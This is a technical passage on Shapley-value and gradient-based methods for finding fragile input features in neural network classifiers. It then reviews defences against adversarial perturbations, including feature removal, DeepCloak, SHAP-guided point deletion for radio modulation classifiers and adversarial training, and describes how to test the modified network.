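The output can vary a lot even when the prediction is unlikely to flip. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) studies target Shapley effects, which replace the output with a variable that is 1 when the output crosses a failure threshold and 0 otherwise. For a classifier, the failure can be a flipped prediction. If the probability of failure is $p$, the variance to divide among the inputs is $p(1-p)$.

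For example, let each loan feature rise or fall by 0.2 with equal probability. The ordinary Shapley effects are the same for every applicant, but the target effects depend on the applicant's score:

| Score | Chance of rejection | Income | Tenure | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3/8 | 69% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1/8 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ordinary Shapley effects | | 64% | 7% | 29% |

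At a score of 0.9, the model rejects the applicant only if all three features move the wrong way. A favourable change in any of them would prevent the rejection, so they share the credit equally. At 0.5, rejection requires a fall in income and a rise in debt, and tenure makes no difference.

Monteiro and colleagues note that simple random sampling takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs to estimate a probability of $10^{-r}$ to within 10%, so estimating the probability of a flip that happens once in a thousand trials takes about 100,000 runs. Earlier ways of estimating target effects worked for about ten inputs or fewer. Their method handles more by reusing one sample of failures for every subset of inputs, and it gives error bounds without running the model again. However, it requires estimating probability densities in many dimensions, which would be hard for the pixels of an image. They designed it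 for simulations of physical systems, such as aircraft, not for neural networks.

### Slopes instead of variance

Neural networks make slopes easy to calculate. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-based Shapley value for global sensitivity analysis and machine learning explainability*, use them to build a payoff with a simple exact solution. If $\partial_i f$ is the slope with respect to feature $i$, their payoff and its Shapley value are

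$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_i f)^2\big]+\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i<j}}\big|\mathbb{E}[\partial_i f\,\partial_j f]\big|,$$

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_i f)^2\big]+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\big|\mathbb{E}[\partial_i f\,\partial_j f]\big|.$$

This score, called DerSHAP, doesn't require sampling coalitions, because one backward pass through a network gives the slopes for every feature. A thousand noisy copies of a photograph would take a thousand backward passes, however many pixels the photograph has.

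The products of slopes can be large even when features don't interact, although Duan and Ökten describe them as interactions. In the loan model, the squared slopes are 9 for income, 1 for tenure and 4 for debt. DerSHAP gives these features 13.5, 3.5 and 8. Tenure gets 14% of the total, twice its 7% share of the variance, only because the other features have steep slopes. An engineer who wants to rank features by sensitivity could leave out the products and use the average squared slopes.

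Slopes also miss sudden changes nearby. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) replaces them with finite differences, which divide the change in output between two values of a feature by the distance between those values. For example, the earlier score of $1-50\max(0,x-0.1)$ has a slope of zero at $x=0$ but falls to zero at $x=0.12$. The average slope between those points is −8.3, which reflects the drop. Global activity scores are not Shapley values. In Yue and Ökten's tests, they were more reliable than slope-based measures on noisy functions and gave comparable results without noise.

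### Players that are already known to be fragile

Another approach is to keep an ordinary payoff and choose players that differ in robustness. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) divides images into frequency bands, from low frequencies that carry broad shapes to high frequencies that carry fine detail. It found that networks trained only on low frequencies were more robust and generalized better than those trained only on high frequencies. A network is therefore more likely to be fragile if high frequencies receive a large share of the credit for its performance.

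*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses the same kind of game. A coalition's payoff is based on the expected log-likelihood of the network's predictions when the images contain only the frequency bands in that coalition. The thesis condenses the Shapley values into a spectral robustness score between 0 and 1. An analyst can evaluate every coalition when there are only a few bands; for example, eight bands form 256 coalitions. But the payoff measures how much information the network uses from each band, not whether an attack succeeds, so a network could have a good score and still be vulnerable to a low-frequency perturbation.

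*Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) applies Shapley values to the individual points of a three-dimensional scan. It argues that networks are vulnerable because they are too sensitive to some of these points, and it uses the values to guide training.

### Choosing a payoff

The four main games suit different problems:

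| Game | Players | High score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cost | Image regions | Access to the region makes attacks much cheaper | A complete attack for every coalition |
| Neuron Shapley | Filters | Attacks rely on the filter more than clean accuracy does | Testing many reduced networks |
| AxFi | Input features | Fixing the feature rules out many adversarial examples | Finding every minimal set and counting its examples |
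| Shapley effects | Uncertain inputs | The input's variation causes much of the output's variation | Many runs, plus conditional sampling if the inputs are dependent |

For a network that reads 30 noisy sensors, Shapley effects with realistic noise are a good starting point, and target effects are better if flips are common enough to sample. Attack cost suits deliberate tampering better, because an attacker will look for a combination of changes that random noise would rarely produce. Attack cost also works for columns of a table if the analyst finds a substitute for the border, such as capping the cost at the largest perturbation of interest so that the empty coalition has a finite payoff.

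Only Ghorbani and Zou checked whether acting on their scores made a network harder to attack, and they used the original attack. An engineer should therefore test any of these rankings with the same equal-budget comparison used for a SHAP ranking. The comparison should include simpler scores, especially the slope and the effect of protecting each feature on its own. The extra computation for Shapley's rule is worthwhile only if it finds more fragile features than those scores do.

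## Removing or hardening the features found

Once perturbation tests confirm that a feature is fragile, an engineer can drop it and retrain the network, limit its values while the network is running, verify the data at the source, or train the network on perturbed copies of the training data. Any of these can leave the network about as easy to fool as before, because the network or the attacker may switch to other features.

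### Dropping a feature and retraining

In the loan model, $f=3x_{\text{income}}+x_{\text{tenure}}-2x_{\text{debt}}$, suppose income and tenure have a correlation of 0.6 and debt is independent of both. An engineer drops income and refits the model to match the old scores as closely as possible. Tenure now partly stands in for income, so its slope rises from 1 to $1+3\times0.6=2.8$.

| | With income | Without income |
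|---|---|---|
| Slope of tenure | 1 | 2.8 |
| Steepest slope of any feature | 3 | 2.8 |
| Largest joint change in score, budget 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Without income, the new model fails to capture a third of the variance in the old scores, yet it is barely harder to attack. Moving every feature by 0.2 changes the score by 28% of a standard deviation, down from 29%. Dropping income is still worthwhile if it was the only input that a fault or an attacker could alter.

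Causal analysis can show which features a model doesn't need. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that look for an outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the values of these variables, the remaining features add no information about the outcome, so an ideal model would predict just as well without them. But features in the blanket can be fragile too. For example, a symptom belongs to a disease's blanket because the disease causes it, even if patients often misreport it.

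### Limiting or verifying a feature's values

An engineer who can't retrain the network can mask the feature by replacing it with a constant, such as its average. This usually lowers accuracy more than retraining without the feature, because the network can't learn to use related features instead. In the loan model, masking income gives a mean squared difference from the old scores of 9, compared with 5.8 for dropping income and refitting.

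Clipping is a milder option that limits a feature to a fixed range. If the engineer clips income to between −2 and 2 standard deviations from the mean, a false entry of 10 counts as 2. Clipping rarely changes ordinary inputs, but it also doesn't reduce the effect of a small perturbation inside the range. It would not have stopped the network-traffic attack by Mangiacapre and colleagues, because every altered value stayed within the feature's valid range.

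Checking inputs at their source can protect a feature without changing the network. A digital signature can show that nobody changed a reading on its way from the sensor, and a second and third sensor can expose a faulty one. If a network uses the median of three thermometer readings, one broken thermometer can't push the value outside the range of the other two. The extra sensors cost money, and the median becomes unreliable if the same fault or attacker affects at least two of them. Source checks also help little when the attacker legitimately creates the input. For example, the owner of a phishing site chooses how many dashes its address contains, so a signature would only confirm that number.

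### DeepCloak

*DeepCloak* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) removes features inside the network, namely outputs of the layer just before the final classification. The method runs each training image and an FGSM-attacked copy through the network and adds up how much each feature changes. It then sets the features with the largest totals to zero, without retraining. The ranking resembles attribution drift, but it uses the features' raw values instead of their SHAP values.

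On CIFAR-10, masking 1% of the 256 internal features of a 164-layer network raised accuracy on attacked images from 29.6% to 39.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. Masking more features helped little:

| Network | Features masked | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164-layer residual network | 2% | 29.6% → 42.3% | 94.3% → 91.3% |
| 164-layer residual network | 6% | 29.6% → 41.7% | 94.3% → 90.2% |
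| Wide residual network | 10% | 25.5% → 29.7% | 95.4% → 94.6% |
| VGG | 10% | 23.6% → 26.3% | 93.6% → 93.4% |
| Small network, MNIST | 10% | 55.9% → 58.4% | 98.3% → 98.1% |

The other three networks gained only 3 or 4 percentage points even with 10% of their features masked. The experiments also tested different masks on the same set of attacked images, instead of designing a new attack for each masked network. Ghorbani and Zou's later experiment, which zeroed filters chosen by Shapley value, had the same limitation.

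### Radio classifiers that delete sampling points

Two related defences use SHAP to choose which inputs to remove. Both protect networks that identify a radio signal's modulation type, which is the way the signal carries information. The researchers used a simulated dataset with 11 modulation types. Each signal has 128 sampling points, with two values at each point.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification*, proceed as follows:

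1. Attack 330 labelled signals with FGSM.
2. Use expected gradients to approximate the SHAP values for each signal's true class, with 5,000 other signals as the background.
3. Add up the values at each sampling point over the signals the network got wrong. For weak attacks, include the signals it got right as well.
4. Delete every point with a negative total from a small training set, and fine-tune the network on the shortened signals.
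5. Delete the same points from incoming signals before classifying them.

The method flagged between 60 and 78 of the 128 points at the four attack strengths tested, so it discarded roughly half of every signal. Reported accuracy under attack rose by 15% to 20%. Fine-tuning without deleting any points did about as well against weak attacks but significantly worse against strong ones.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*. A separate network first checks whether a signal has been attacked, and sends about 97% of clean signals straight to the original classifier. From the rest, the defence deletes only the points with the most negative totals, since a point that misleads the network about one modulation type may help with another. It then fine-tunes the classifier on 2,000 attacked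 signals. The sender has to transmit some signals with known labels, which are assumed to suffer the same attack as the real traffic. Reducing the number of these labelled signals from 330 to 40 lowered accuracy by about 9% under the strongest PGD attack.

The largest gains were against the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. Dong and colleagues set a budget and a step size for each test and always took ten steps, so BIM couldn't use the whole budget:

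| Stated budget | Most that BIM could change a value | Gain over the unprotected network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 38% |
| 0.075 | 0.03 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 51% |

With a budget of 0.1, the PGD attack could also move a value by at most 0.04, because it started up to 0.03 from the original signal and took ten steps of 0.001. FGSM used the full budget, and the gain against it was about 25%.

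In both studies, the attacker knew the original network but not the defence. The researchers designed each perturbation for a network that reads 128 points, then deleted some of the points and changed the network's weights. Many perturbations would stop working after such a change, whichever points were deleted. Deleting a fixed list of points doesn't hide the new network's gradients, so an attacker who knew the defence could follow them to design new perturbations.

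Neither study reports results for deleting the same number of points at random, so it is unclear how much SHAP contributed. The negative totals at some points are weak evidence that those points are fragile. By the efficiency property, the SHAP values for the true class sum to its probability minus the background average. When an attack pushes the probability below that average, some points must have negative values, even if they are no more fragile than the others.

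### Separating fragile features from useful ones

All these methods depend on engineers being able to remove what makes a network fragile while keeping what makes it accurate. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether this is possible for non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

They first tried to build a training set without such patterns. They took an adversarially trained network, which relies mostly on robust features, and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer for each CIFAR-10 training image. They then started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity. The result received the first image's label. Since the starting image had nothing to do with that label, the only useful patterns in the new image should be those the robust network used. As a control, they built another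 training set in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set without showing them any attacked images:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked, $L_2$ budget 0.25 | Attacked, $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

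Changing only the data made the network much more robust, although it remained well behind adversarial training on both ordinary and attacked images.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the non-robust features and made the robust ones useless. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a chosen wrong class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat". When they chose the wrong classes at random, a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

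A small perturbation might leave some robust evidence for the new label, which could explain part of this result. A further experiment therefore used a fixed rule in which, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. The visible shapes were then consistently paired with the wrong class, so learning from them would reduce accuracy on the test images. The network still classified 43.7% of those images correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the earlier experiment and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

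The second experiment shows that a network can lose real predictive information when it stops using non-robust features, but not that these features are separate from robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that the two kinds overlap. They trained networks on relabelled images like those in the second experiment, then tested them on images built from a robust network's features, like those in the first. If non-robust features were independent of robust ones, the networks should have learned nothing that helped them classify the test images.

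On CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10% of these test images right, networks trained with random wrong labels got 21% to 23% right, and those trained with a fixed rule got 11% to 14%. With nine ImageNet classes, where guessing would get 11%, the ranges were 24% to 31% and 22% to 24%, respectively. The fixed-rule result on CIFAR-10 is only slightly better than chance, but without any overlap it should have been worse, because the visible shapes pointed to the wrong class.

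Springer and colleagues conclude that some non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns. For example, a network might recognise a dog partly by the texture of its nose. An attacker can change that texture without changing the dog's shape, but an engineer who removed all trace of the texture from the data would also remove some real evidence that the picture shows a dog.

### What later work has changed

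Later studies have weakened the claim that robust training data can produce a robust network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack to test networks trained on such data. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks, including one that doesn't need gradients. In one comparison with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.4% under AutoAttack and 14.4% under PGD.

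Li and colleagues also questioned how useful non-robust features are. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tried three methods that learn from images without labels, such as by filling in hidden patches. For each method, they divided its accuracy after learning from either robust or non-robust features by its accuracy after learning from the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one kind of training. These features still matter to an engineer whose classifier was trained with labels, because the classifier may rely on them.

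*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with $L_\infty$ attacks. At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on robust images classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly. At 8/255 it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. To find out why, the researchers used this network's features to build another set of images, which looked much more like the control images than the robust ones. This suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. Even robust patterns contain fragile parts, and ordinary training does not discourage a network from using them. The same thing happens with the loan model, which learns another fragile way to use the remaining data after the engineer changes it.

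The study also tested sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, accuracy was below 1% with or without it. The method mainly removed blind spots specific to one set of weights. The average perturbation needed to manipulate real patterns in the data stayed at 0.013 per pixel, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

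### Adversarial training as the comparison

Adversarial training is the natural baseline for judging any SHAP-guided defence because it doesn't require ranking features. At each training step, an attack searches for the input changes that most increase the current network's error, and the network trains on the altered inputs. If the network starts to rely on a different fragile feature, the next attack can exploit it.

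In the loan model, training against an attacker who can change only income discourages a steep slope for income but not for tenure, so some of income's weight may move to tenure. If the attacker can change every feature by the same amount, moving weight between features doesn't reduce the damage, because the damage depends on the total size of the slopes. Targeted training therefore suits a known fault in a few inputs, while full adversarial training suits an attacker who can change them all.

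Full adversarial training with seven attack steps per batch, as Ilyas and colleagues used, takes roughly eight times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 4 to 6 percentage points in the two studies above, and it protects mainly against the kind and size of perturbation used in training.

The 2025 radio study compared its SHAP-guided defence with adversarial training. The SHAP-guided defence did better overall, especially against strong attacks, while adversarial training with PGD was competitive against weak PGD attacks. Both methods trained on perturbations of up to 0.025, but the tests went up to 0.1, and only the SHAP-guided defence received labelled examples of the current attack. The study did not test either method against an attack designed for its final network with the defence in place,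 where adversarial training would be expected to have the advantage. The comparison by Sharma and colleagues was about detecting attacked traffic, not repairing the classifier.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) adjust adversarial training using attributions based on slopes rather than SHAP values. For each image, they find the smallest set of pixels that accounts for half of the total slope and leave those pixels unperturbed during training. They aim to let the network keep useful but fragile features that full adversarial training would discourage.

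They trained networks on three image datasets, repeated each experiment five times and tested the networks with AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They report higher accuracy on ordinary images than with standard adversarial training, and equal or better robustness. The improvement was largest for small perturbations. In a separate study, people almost always failed to notice these.

Surprisingly, robustness didn't suffer, even though the method exempts the pixels that a slope ranking would mark as most fragile. An earlier method, PART, does nearly the reverse by reducing perturbations outside the important regions. Redgrave and Czajka compared six training strategies, but none exempted a random set of pixels of the same size, so the benefit may come partly from training against a weaker attack. Their method also wouldn't save compute as a substitute for adversarial training, because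 the slopes for its automatic masks come from a network that has already been adversarially trained.

### Testing the modified network

After any of these changes, the engineer has a different network, and the old ranking and the old attacked inputs may not apply to it. A fair test has four parts:

1. Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs that played no part in choosing or training the defence.
2. Recompute the SHAP values with the same payoff and background population, and look for features that have moved up the ranking.
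3. Repeat the equal-budget perturbation test on every feature, including those that seemed safe before.
4. Attack the complete modified system, including any mask, clipping or detector, with an attacker who knows how it works.

The second step can miss a new weakness for the same reasons SHAP could miss the old one, so it doesn't replace the third step. In the fourth step, the attack needs enough iterations to use its whole budget. It should also include a method that doesn't rely on gradients, because clipping and rounding can make the gradient zero even where a larger change would still flip the prediction.

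The old attacked inputs are still useful for comparison. Suppose an attack flips 60% of predictions before the change. Afterwards, the same altered inputs flip 20%, but a new attack of the same size flips 55%. The defence has then weakened the old perturbations without making the network much harder to attack.

The engineer should also modify and retrain several copies of the network in the same way, but with randomly chosen features. If those copies resist the new attack equally well, the improvement came from the retraining or from having fewer inputs, not from the SHAP ranking.
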